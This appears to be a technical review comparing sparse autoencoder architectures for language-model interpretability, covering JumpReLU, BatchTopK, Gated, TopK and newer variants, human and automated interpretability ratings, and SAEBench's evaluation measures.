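After training, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Gated SAEs all have a JumpReLU encoder. BatchTopK has one because its threshold is then fixed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed when they introduced the Gated SAE that its tied weights give it one too, although a Gated latent whose threshold is zero or below behaves like an ordinary ReLU latent.

JumpReLU and Gated SAEs have a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK has one for the whole dictionary. Separate thresholds can be absorbed into the weights, so having only one is not a serious restriction, although the forum post on Anthropic's training method gave it as the reason for expecting JumpReLU to be better. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to prepare JumpReLU SAEs for further training. For a latent with a threshold of 0.5, a decoder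 direction of length one and a pre-activation of 0.8, dividing the encoder weights and bias by 0.5 raises the pre-activation to 1.6 and the threshold to 1. Halving the decoder direction then brings the latent's contribution back to a length of 0.8. Rescaling every latent by its own threshold in this way gives an SAE with identical reconstructions and a threshold of 1 throughout.

A single threshold therefore limits what an SAE can compute only if its decoder directions must all have the same length. If the lengths can vary, differences in quality between these three designs must come from the weights and thresholds that training finds. The gradient of the sparsity penalty updates the encoder directions in a Gated SAE but only the thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE. BatchTopK has no such penalty, and its threshold is the level that separates the activations it keeps from those it sets to zero.

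TopK is the exception because its cut-off changes from token to token, so no fixed threshold can reproduce it exactly. The table compares all four designs.

| | Gated | TopK | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the sparsity | λ, through an L1 penalty on the gate | k on every token | λ, through an L0 penalty, or a target L0 | k on average across a batch |
| Threshold in use | One per latent | Changes with each token | One per latent | One for the dictionary |
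| Shrinkage | Almost none (γ close to 1) | No average shrinkage in OpenAI's test | No cause in the loss | No cause in the loss |
| Remedy for dead latents | Resampling, or a length-weighted penalty with an unfrozen decoder | AuxK and matched initial weights | No separate remedy in DeepMind's runs | AuxK |
| Extra training cost | Second decoder pass, 50% more compute per update | Partial sort on each token, plus AuxK | None of these | Selection across the batch, plus AuxK |
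| Latents firing on over 10% of tokens | Fewest | More than Gated | More than Gated, similar to or fewer than TopK | Not reported by Bussmann and colleagues |

BatchTopK has no added penalty for latents that fire often, so there is no obvious reason to expect fewer high-frequency latents than in a TopK SAE. It can keep a latent active on half of all tokens if the latent's activations on those tokens are strong enough.

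### Sparsemax selection

Two papers from 2026 replace the threshold with a more flexible function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, use sparsemax, a function that sets a new cut-off τ for each token without needing a value of k:

f = z − τ where z > τ, and 0 elsewhere, with τ chosen so that the outputs sum to 1

The number of active latents depends on the gaps between the scores. If token A's values of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 were sparsemax scores, τ would be 4 and only the first latent would be active. For token B's scores of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, τ would be 0.25 and two latents would be active, with values of 0.75 and 0.25. BatchTopK gave three latents to A and one to B. A sparsemax SAE would learn scores on a different scale, but a latent that scored far enough above the others would still make them all inactive, however high their scores.

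Wang and colleagues also change the architecture. Their SAE uses language models' attention mechanism, and its encoder and decoder both use the same set of learned vectors. Because the encoder's outputs sum to 1, every reconstruction is a weighted average of the decoder's vectors.

They compared this SAE with all four 2024 designs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The table shows the normalised error on web text for four dictionary widths.

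| Design | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.489 |
| TopK | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| JumpReLU | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| BatchTopK | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Sparsemax | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax's error is about 24% to 64% lower than the best rival's at every width. But Wang and colleagues don't give L0 for these runs. They set k = 32 for TopK and BatchTopK and used one fixed penalty weight for the ReLU-based designs, but left the sparsemax SAE's sparsity free to vary. If it used more latents per token, it could have a lower error without being a better design.

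The baseline results are also odd. TopK's error quadruples when the dictionary doubles from 3,072 to 6,144 latents, then falls to its lowest value at 12,288. Gated SAEs get steadily worse as they widen, which contradicts the other comparisons of this design. These figures are not reliable enough to estimate how much sparsemax improves the sparsity–reconstruction curve.

The image experiments suggest a clearer use for sparsemax, which may help researchers choose k. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the sparsemax SAE activated an average of 24 latents per sample. Wang and colleagues then retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24 instead of 32 and tested how well a few latents per class could classify pictures of food. With five latents, BatchTopK's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 44.5%. TopK's accuracy also rose in most settings, but with a single latent it fell from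 8.6% to 1.0%. The test used only one set of images.

### Rational functions

Yin and colleagues keep the usual encoder and decoder but replace the activation function with a rational function (one polynomial divided by another). All latents share it, and the encoder sets negative outputs to zero. The change adds 20 trainable parameters to the SAE (18 coefficients and two scales).

A threshold function leaves large pre-activations unchanged. If these tend to be slightly too high or too low, for example because directions overlap, a curved function can correct them. Yin and colleagues prove that a rational SAE can always match a ReLU SAE at the same L0. They also prove that it can beat JumpReLU, and TopK when k is large enough, if the pre-activations' values predict some of the remaining error. That condition has to be tested on real SAEs.

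The experiments started from published SAEs. The rational function was fitted to the existing activation function, and then all the weights were trained on about 20 million more tokens. A penalty with a target, similar to JumpReLU's, kept L0 within 2% of its original value. The table gives results for eight SAEs. A latent counts as live here if it fired at least once in about 4 million tokens.

| Original SAE | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Increase in model loss, before / after | Live latents, before / after |
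|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, ReLU | 51 | 3.0% | 0.142 / 0.101 | 100% / 92.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, TopK | 32 | 9.3% | 0.114 / 0.096 | 100% / 99.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 501 | 75.4% | 0.114 / 0.018 | 74.9% / 83.0% |
| Pythia-160M, JumpReLU | 314 | 5.0% | 0.036 / 0.035 | 26.1% / 25.7% |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 640 | 13.3% | 0.010 / 0.007 | 23.3% / 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 1,272 | 69.2% | 0.031 / 0.016 | 75.2% / 72.1% |
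| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | 712 | 0.9% | 0.016 / 0.016 | 96.2% / 96.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, TopK | 640 | 4.9% | 0.031 / 0.031 | 97.3% / 97.7% |

The largest gains are for ReLU SAEs, which have no threshold. Extra training alone does not explain these gains. When Yin and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on a Pythia-160M SAE with an L0 of about 122 but held the activation function fixed, the squared error fell by 2%, compared with 35% when the function could change. The learned function had a smooth jump near zero, much like the threshold built into the 2024 designs. At L0s of about 40 and 80, the full procedure closed about 80% of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

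SAEs that already had a threshold gained much less. In the same control, at an L0 of about 160, the full procedure reduced JumpReLU's error by 2% and TopK's by 5%. On Pythia-160M, the gain for TopK grew from 0.6% at an L0 of 20 to 13.3% at 640 in the narrowest dictionaries. The biggest improvements are at L0s well above the range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing designs. Yin and colleagues did not test Gated or BatchTopK SAEs, and they do not claim that the latents become easier to interpret.

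In the table, the share of live latents for TopK at k = 640 rises from 23.3% to 100%. Only about 950 of the original SAE's 4,096 latents were alive, so an average token activated two thirds of the live ones. Pythia-160M's activations have only 768 entries, so a code with 640 active latents is dense. Reviving more than 3,000 latents reduced the error by only 13%.

The rational function may not be what revived the dead latents either. The extra training included a loss similar to AuxK, which is meant to revive dead latents. In the control on a JumpReLU SAE, training with the activation function held fixed raised the share of live latents from 81.0% to 99.9%, and letting the function change added only 0.1 points. Yin and colleagues did not run this control at k = 640. In some wider dictionaries, the share of live latents fell. For a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 20, it fell from 90.3%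 to 70.5%, and the error rose slightly.

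## Interpretability ratings and early tests on tasks

An SAE can achieve a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction and still have latents that are harder to understand. Early in 2024, Anthropic tried a tanh penalty, which levels off as activations grow. It improved both L0 and loss recovered, but Anthropic dropped it because the latents were harder to interpret. The papers on Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs each include some check on the latents themselves. Bussmann and colleagues did not run one for BatchTopK.

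### Blinded human ratings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded study comparing Gated and ReLU SAEs. Raters saw one latent at a time in random order, without knowing which SAE, layer or site it came from. They looked for an explanation of the latent's behaviour, especially on the text that activated it most strongly, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. However, because of a bug, raters saw the latents from Gemma-7B's attention outputs separately, so they knew the site of those latents.

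Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The analysis matched each Gated latent with a ReLU latent that the same rater had judged at the same layer and site. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average.

| Model | Pairs | 90% interval for the difference | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | −0.07 to 0.33 | .15 |
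| Gemma-7B | 96 | −0.04 to 0.29 | .13 |
| Both | 171 | 0 to 0.26 | .060 |

The width of the last interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. If Gated latents were really 0.1 points worse than ReLU latents, the measured advantage of 0.13 would be off by nearly three standard errors. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that gating does not make latents less interpretable.

The study was too small to reliably detect a modest improvement. With this standard error, a measured difference has to exceed about 0.13 to be significant at the 5% level, so a true difference of 0.13 would reach significance only about half the time. A study of this size would detect a difference of 0.20, equivalent to one latent in five moving up a grade, about 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.13 as reliably would take about 390 pairs.

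The JumpReLU paper repeated the exercise on Gemma 2 9B with Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. At each of nine sites, the team chose three SAEs of each design, with L0s close to 20, 75 and 150, or 81 in total. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. This time they saw examples from the whole range of a latent's activations and decided whether the latent mostly represented a single concept. The three designs had similar distributions of ratings.

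Each design received 135 ratings. If about half of a design's latents were rated "Yes", the 95% interval would extend about 8 percentage points either way. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points between two designs. Detecting a 5-point difference that reliably would require about 1,600 ratings per design. The result rules out a large loss of interpretability in any of the three designs, but there are too few ratings to rank them.

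In June 2024, Anthropic ran a blind test of 100 latents from standard, Gated and TopK SAEs. It rated each latent on two five-point scales, one for how consistently its activating examples fitted a pattern and one for how complex that pattern was, from a single token to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". It found no discernible difference between the runs, but warned that its error bars were probably too narrow because a couple of unintelligible latents could noticeably change an average.

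Anthropic did not show its raters the weakest activations, because these look noticeably different in Gated and TopK SAEs and would have revealed the design. Anthropic also doubted that they matter much for interpretability. But the 2024 designs were partly meant to remove spurious weak activations, and this test could not show whether the designs had done so.

Random samples of latents also rarely include the most frequent ones. In the JumpReLU paper's comparison, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on over 10% of tokens, so a random sample of 135 has at most about an 8% chance of including one. The paper reports that high-frequency JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable, though this improves as the SAE gets sparser. Anthropic examined TopK SAEs with k = 100 and found dozens of latents that fired on over 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. It was much less concerned about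 the densest latents at k = 20, and recommended using TopK's better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction to train sparser SAEs.

### Automated scores

Having a language model do the rating makes much larger samples affordable. The JumpReLU study used Google's Gemini Flash:

1. Gemini Flash receives text sequences that activate the latent to different degrees, with each activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 10.
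2. It writes an explanation of what the latent responds to.
3. Using the explanation, but without seeing the true activations, it predicts the latent's activation on every token of the same sequences.
4. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Suppose a latent has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 on "the old dog and puppy". A model given the explanation "the word dog" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.75, even though the explanation misses one of the two words that activate the latent.

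The team scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher mean correlation than Gated latents, but scores varied far more within each design than the means differed between designs. Latents from an SAE with random weights scored much lower but still clearly above zero, so part of any score reflects patterns that training did not create.

The sample is large enough, with about 50,000 latents per design, but the comparison pools SAEs with very different L0s, so it does not show which design has the more interpretable latents at the same L0. The scoring method is also lenient, because the model predicts activations on the same sequences it used to write the explanation. An explanation that only lists the activating words could score well without applying to any other text.

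Gao and colleagues also point out that, under automated scoring of this kind, explanations do well mostly by covering the cases where the latent fires and lose little for being too broad. In one example, a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" gets a high score. They scored 400 latents from each of their GPT-2 SAEs and found it hard to see any trend with width or k, except for the very dense solutions at high k.

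Anthropic reported a clearer benefit in its June notes. It used a similar method to test 200 to 250 latents from each of four runs. The latents of a Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 were about as predictable as those of a standard SAE that was sparser but had much worse reconstruction. Anthropic suggested that the task might simply be easier for the newer SAEs, because they have fewer weak activations to predict.

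### Telling latents apart

In August 2024 Anthropic compared a wider set of SAE variants using two kinds of test. In the sort test, the language model Claude sees the strongest examples for two latents and has to say which one a new example activates, so guessing would be right half the time.

The contrastive test starts with a concept, such as photosynthesis or sham elections. Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves the concept. When a latent fires on only one of the sentences, Claude uses the examples that activate the latent most strongly to predict which sentence it was. This can expose a latent that seems to represent flowers but fires on one kind of flower and not another, because both sentences would appear to match the latent and Claude could only guess between them.

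Anthropic trained the SAEs on a medium-sized language model, with about 260,000 latents in its standard configuration. At a given squared error, the newer variants had a lower L0 than the standard SAE and did better on Anthropic's tests. This is the most direct evidence from 2024 that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction can come with more interpretable latents. The differences among the newer variants were small, and Anthropic thought its tests were not precise enough to rank them. It suggested choosing between them on other grounds, such as ease of use.

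The way Anthropic chose its measures weakens this evidence somewhat. It kept three of many candidates, choosing ones that improved along with the training loss when it varied the width or training time of standard SAEs. It justified this by saying it already strongly expected lower loss to mean better latents. Selecting measures that agree with the training objective makes it less surprising that designs with better curves also scored well. The chosen version of the sort test also used randomly paired latents, which should be easier to tell apart than closely related ones.

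The tanh penalty did better in these tests than it had earlier. Its frequently active latents were about as common and as interpretable as those of the other variants. Anthropic's best guess was that its improved training recipe from April explained the change, though it had not tested this. If so, the earlier failure was due less to the penalty than to how Anthropic had trained the SAE.

### OpenAI's tests of TopK

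Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged in the JumpReLU paper that it is unclear how well human and automated ratings reflect usefulness in practice. A month earlier, Gao and colleagues had argued that the goal of an SAE is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Gao's group therefore added measures that do not depend on a general impression of each latent.

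The first test checks whether the SAE has a latent for an expected concept. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive, whether a person is alive and whether a text is in a given language. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on every latent separately and recorded the lowest prediction loss from any single latent, called the probe loss. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs generally had a lower probe loss than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and both did much better than individual entries of the residual stream. The gain in sparsity and reconstruction therefore carried over to this test, although Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy. It also relies on the language model representing each chosen concept with a single direction.

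The second measure tests whether a simple rule can predict when a latent fires. Their version of a program called Neuron to Graph (N2G) builds these rules from text, as short token patterns with wildcards. It takes a passage that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, and puts a wildcard in place of each remaining token that could be anything.

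A rule's precision is the share of its predicted activations that are real, and its recall is the share of real activations that it predicts. At equal width and similar L0, rules for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of rules for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision (over 0.9 times as high). For example, if the ReLU rules had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30, the TopK rules might have 0.54 and 0.45. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, would then rise from 0.40 to 0.49.

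Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. N2G counts every activation equally, however weak, so a ReLU latent loses recall for each faint activation that fits no pattern. These faint activations also hinder anyone reading a random sample of a latent's activations. But adding a threshold to the ReLU SAE after training might remove much of this disadvantage, as it closed part of the reconstruction gap.

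The third measure is the sparsity of a latent's effects on the model's output. Gao and colleagues set one latent to zero, let the model run on, and recorded how its scores for every possible next token changed over 16 positions. From these changes they calculated the effective share of outputs affected:

share = (sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes × number of changes)

If removing a latent changed 5% of the scores equally and left the rest unchanged, the share would be 5%. For the SAE latents it was 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for individual entries of the residual stream. These figures come from SAEs of different widths and values of k, so they support using SAE latents in general but do not show whether TopK is better than ReLU.

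The best level of sparsity differed across the three measures. Lowering k made latents easier to explain with token patterns, but raising it improved probe loss and made the effects on the output sparser. These last two measures got worse again at k = 512, where many latents fire constantly. Anthropic read the results as showing that, on GPT-2, probe loss was best at an L0 of 64 to 128 and the effects were sparsest at 128 to 256. Increasing the width generally improved all three measures. Still, Gao and colleagues judged that many random activations of their latents, especially on GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well enough.

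### Editing names in GPT-2 small

A useful dictionary should also let researchers change one thing a model represents without disturbing the rest. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested this on indirect object identification, a task that earlier work had traced through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The relevant activations depend mainly on three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

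Because these attributes are known, the team could build a reference dictionary by hand, with one direction for each value of each attribute. Subtracting the Mary direction and adding the Mike direction makes GPT-2 behave much as if the prompt had named Mike.

For an SAE, the test uses the activations from both prompts, one with Mary and one with Mike. An algorithm removes a few latents active on the first prompt and adds a few active on the second, choosing those that bring the edited activation closest to the second prompt's. The researchers then compare the model's output after this edit with its output when they replace the whole activation. They also record how much of the activation the edit removed, because an edit that replaces nearly everything would succeed trivially. The latents don't need a human explanation.

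In the original experiments, plain ReLU SAEs found interpretable latents but were worse than the reference dictionary at controlling the model. The team then trained the SAEs more carefully, using only prompts from this task, and limited each edit to swapping one latent for another, as edits with the reference dictionary do. Under these conditions, Gated SAEs outperformed plain SAEs in every comparison and came close to the reference dictionary, although their edits removed more of the activation.

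TopK did even better than Gated in most cases. The exception was edits to the name that appears once, when the algorithm had to choose latents by how well they matched that name. TopK did better overall even though the team set k = 3 everywhere, because the task has three attributes, while the Gated and plain SAEs used the best of several penalty strengths at each site. The ranking of plain, Gated and TopK SAEs on this test, which none of them was trained for, broadly follows their order on OpenAI's measures of fidelity.

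The training metrics also predicted which SAEs would edit well. At each site, the team compared 56 SAEs, from 14 points in training and four penalty strengths. Sparser SAEs tended to produce edited activations closer to the target. The share of the model's performance recovered by the reconstructions was a weaker and less consistent predictor. The correlation with sparsity may partly reflect training time, since an SAE late in training can be both sparser and better at editing. The team measured closeness to the target activation rather than the change in the model's output.

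This is strong evidence for a narrow case, since the SAEs were trained on only one kind of sentence. Makelov and colleagues had found that making the same edits with SAEs trained on general text required changing more latents. They had also found a failure that better reconstruction might not fix. When an activation contained two relevant concepts, the plain SAEs tended to learn only the larger one, even if it was only slightly larger. The smaller concept can matter just as much to the model's output, but leaving it out adds less to the squared error.

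### Finding the pieces on a board

Board games provide many more known features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves from chess and Othello games. Linear classifiers trained on the models' activations can still recover the position of nearly every piece, so a good SAE should have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

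The study measures this in two ways. For coverage, it finds the latent that best detects each board property and averages the F1 scores of those latents. For board reconstruction, it uses 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95% precise for some property, then uses those latents to predict the whole board in 1,000 other games. A latent that fires only when there is both a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 helps to reconstruct the board, but it scores low on coverage because it doesn't fire in most positions that have either piece.

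The paper's comparison includes ReLU and Gated SAEs but not TopK, JumpReLU or BatchTopK. The paper also introduces p-annealing, a training method that raises each activation in the L1 penalty to the power p and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, an activation of 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as an activation of 1. At p = 0.2, it adds only about 1.6 times as much, so the penalty comes closer to counting active latents.

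ReLU SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty, both on the usual metrics and on coverage. The p-annealed SAEs had coverage comparable to that of Gated SAEs. Both new measures were highest near the elbow of the sparsity–reconstruction curve, where additional active latents start to improve reconstruction much less. SAEs from this region also had the most coherent latents on manual inspection. The curve was therefore a good guide for choosing an SAE's sparsity.

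L0 and loss recovered were less reliable guides for other choices. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on these metrics, but the wider ones found more of the board. In chess, Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than ReLU SAEs with p-annealing, yet the paper describes their coverage as comparable. Elsewhere it describes the two methods as similar on the usual metrics and p-annealing as clearly better on the new board measures. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but in both, p-annealing does better relative to Gated SAEs on the board measures than on the usual metrics.

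Even the best SAEs scored well below the linear classifiers. For the positions of chess pieces, the best SAE coverage was 0.48 and the best board reconstruction was 0.85, while the linear classifiers scored 0.98. The table gives F1 scores for more complex chess properties. Its last column is for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which had no training on chess.

| Property | Linear classifier | Best SAE coverage | Best coverage, random model |
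|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Legal destination squares | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The "in check" latent clearly reflects something the chess model learned. The high score for the queen does not clearly show learning, because an SAE can do almost as well from surface patterns in the text. The linear classifier can easily detect from the trained model whether the player could give check, but the best SAE latent detects this hardly better than a latent from the random model.

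## How SAEBench ranked the designs

The 2024 studies each compared a few designs, and each team trained its SAEs differently. For SAEBench, released in March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs with one open-source library, on the same data in the same order, and scored them on eight measures. One measure is loss recovered, and the other seven concern the latents themselves or what a researcher can do with them.

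The seven designs are ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka. P-annealing, which comes from the study of chess and Othello models, gradually changes the L1 penalty. Matryoshka SAEs use the BatchTopK encoder with a different loss. The ReLU SAEs followed Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, so the baseline is stronger than the 2023 version.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0s from 20 to 640. They did this on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, for a total of 252 SAEs. Only the TopK family can hit a target L0 exactly, so the actual values ranged from 20 to about 1,000.

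SAEBench trained every SAE with the same recipe, which makes the comparison cleaner but may not suit every design equally. It used 500 million tokens for each, a sixteenth of what DeepMind used for its JumpReLU SAEs. Checkpoints showed that the TopK and ReLU SAEs reached most of their final scores by 50 million tokens. SAEBench did not check JumpReLU SAEs this way, and their thresholds can be slow to settle, so their scores may be a little too low.

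### What each test computes

In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, describes a latent and then predicts which of 14 passages activate it. Two of the passages are those that activate the latent most strongly, two more are sampled in proportion to their activation, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents that are not dead. If a latent fires on none of the random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would score 71% (10 of 14), so differences between SAEs have to fit into the upper part of the scale.

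Every sampled latent counts equally in that average. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the latents that contribute most to an SAE's total activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest. An SAE can therefore have a good average even if the latents a researcher sees most often are hard to interpret.

Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a few, can predict a labelled concept. It covers 35 yes-or-no tasks on professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each text, Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's activation over the tokens. They pick the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and train a classifier on those latents alone. They mostly report its accuracy for k = 1. All the SAEs did much better than single entries of Gemma's residual stream, which reached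 an accuracy of 0.65.

The absorption test detects a failure that the sparsity–reconstruction curve can hide. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but if the decoder direction of the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the general latent can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, so a design could improve its curve partly through more absorption. The general latent then fires on most words that begin with S but misses an arbitrary few, which makes it misleading to interpret and unreliable as a detector. Absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

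To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier for each first letter on the language model's own activations. The classifier gives them a direction for the letter. Sparse probing identifies the main latent for that letter, or several if the concept has split. For each word that the classifier gets right, they then measure how much each latent contributes along the letter's direction. If the main latents supply less than the original activation contains, the score for that word is

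absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of main latents + contribution of other latents)

and otherwise it is zero. If the main latent contributes 1 on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, the absorption is 0.75. The final score is the average over all the words. The published settings place almost no limit on which other latents count, so, taken literally, a latent that happens to overlap slightly with the letter's direction also adds to the score.

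RAVEL, a test from earlier work on language models, measures whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone. The facts concern cities and Nobel Prize winners. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. A supervised method with more trainable parameters reached 0.87, which is a rough ceiling.

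Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier with a known bias. One version uses short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers find the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, set them to zero, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set:

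SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If zeroing 20 latents raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.77, and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is (0.77 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.4. An SAE can score high only if it represents gender in a few latents that do not also represent profession.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes without needing a biased dataset. For example, the researchers train a classifier for each of five professions and zero the latents most relevant to "dentist". If the dentist classifier loses 25 points of accuracy and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.22. Karvonen and colleagues tried zeroing between 5 and 500 latents for both SCR and TPP, and mainly report results for 20, few enough for a person to inspect. They chose to zero latents because steering a few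 important ones can change a model's behaviour even when the rest of the concept is spread over many others.

The unlearning test measures how well a sparse autoencoder can be used to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. It selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology text but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to large negative values whenever they fire. The score comes from the setting that most reduces accuracy on the biology questions while preserving at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough for this method on only one of the available unlearning tests.

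### The curve and the other rankings

At an L0 below 100, the designs differ clearly in their sparsity–reconstruction tradeoff, with BatchTopK best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappear, and only p-annealing and ReLU still do worse. The table compares these results with the other measures for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

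| Measure | Best | ReLU's position | Other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK | Last | TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, in that order |
| Loss recovered, L0 100 to 500 | Most designs level | Behind | p-annealing also behind |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | Last | p-annealing better than Gated |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Last | Often hard to separate |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Last | Often hard to separate |
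| TPP | Matryoshka | Last | Often hard to separate |
| Probing with one latent | Matryoshka best or near best at L0 40 to 200 | Best overall at L0 above 200 | All within a narrow range |
| Automated interpretability | Matryoshka and BatchTopK among the best | No general deficit reported | Many below Matryoshka |
| Unlearning | No leader reported | Comparable to the others | Often hard to separate |

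The automated interpretability entries for Matryoshka and BatchTopK come from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same baseline SAEs.

Three results conflict with the order on the curve. Matryoshka is fifth of seven at low L0, but the SAEBench paper ranks it first on five of the eight measures. P-annealing recovers less of the model's loss than Gated but consistently has less absorption. ReLU is last on the curve, but ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 do best on one-latent probing.

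Some of these reversals are stronger than others. In their online summary, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka as only "near best" on sparse probing, which leaves four clear leads. They don't explain the ReLU result, which comes from a test on which the designs scored similarly, at L0s higher than most researchers use. Matryoshka's lead on absorption is much larger, so it is the best reason to doubt that the curve ranks dictionaries correctly.

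### Whether the 2024 designs beat ReLU

Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK all did better than ReLU on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, as well as on loss recovered. These results are broader evidence for the 2024 designs than the earlier tests on names, board games and token patterns. A weak baseline is also a less likely explanation for the gains, because the ReLU SAEs were trained with the improved recipe on the same data.

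The absorption ranking depended on how the ReLU baseline was trained. In an earlier version of the benchmark, from December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had significantly worse absorption than ReLU SAEs trained with the 2023 recipe. When they switched to the April 2024 recipe, the result reversed, and ReLU had the highest absorption. They concluded that the old ReLU SAEs had shown less absorption because so many of their latents were dead. A dictionary with many dead latents has fewer specific latents to take over cases from the general ones.

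The December version also took its JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which DeepMind had trained on different data and for much longer. Absorption increases with training time, so that comparison was also unfair to JumpReLU. The later suite removes both problems.

The advantage over ReLU did not extend to every test. ReLU performed comparably on unlearning and did well on probing at high L0. In this comparison, designs with better reconstruction also disentangled concepts better, but they did not detect every labelled concept better.

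### The order among the four

Whether these designs beat ReLU is a separate question from how they compare with each other. Karvonen and colleagues found it "often difficult to differentiate" BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing autoencoders on SAEBench's measures. Their order on the sparsity-reconstruction curve gives little guidance for choosing between them.

Later comparisons on the same language model agree. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAEs whose latents can be positive or negative, includes scores for ordinary TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at two layers of Gemma 2 2B. Its table inverts the scores for unlearning and absorption, so higher is better throughout.

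| Test | TopK, layer 12 | JumpReLU, layer 12 | TopK, layer 14 | JumpReLU, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Absorption | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SCR | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| TPP | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Sparse probing | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

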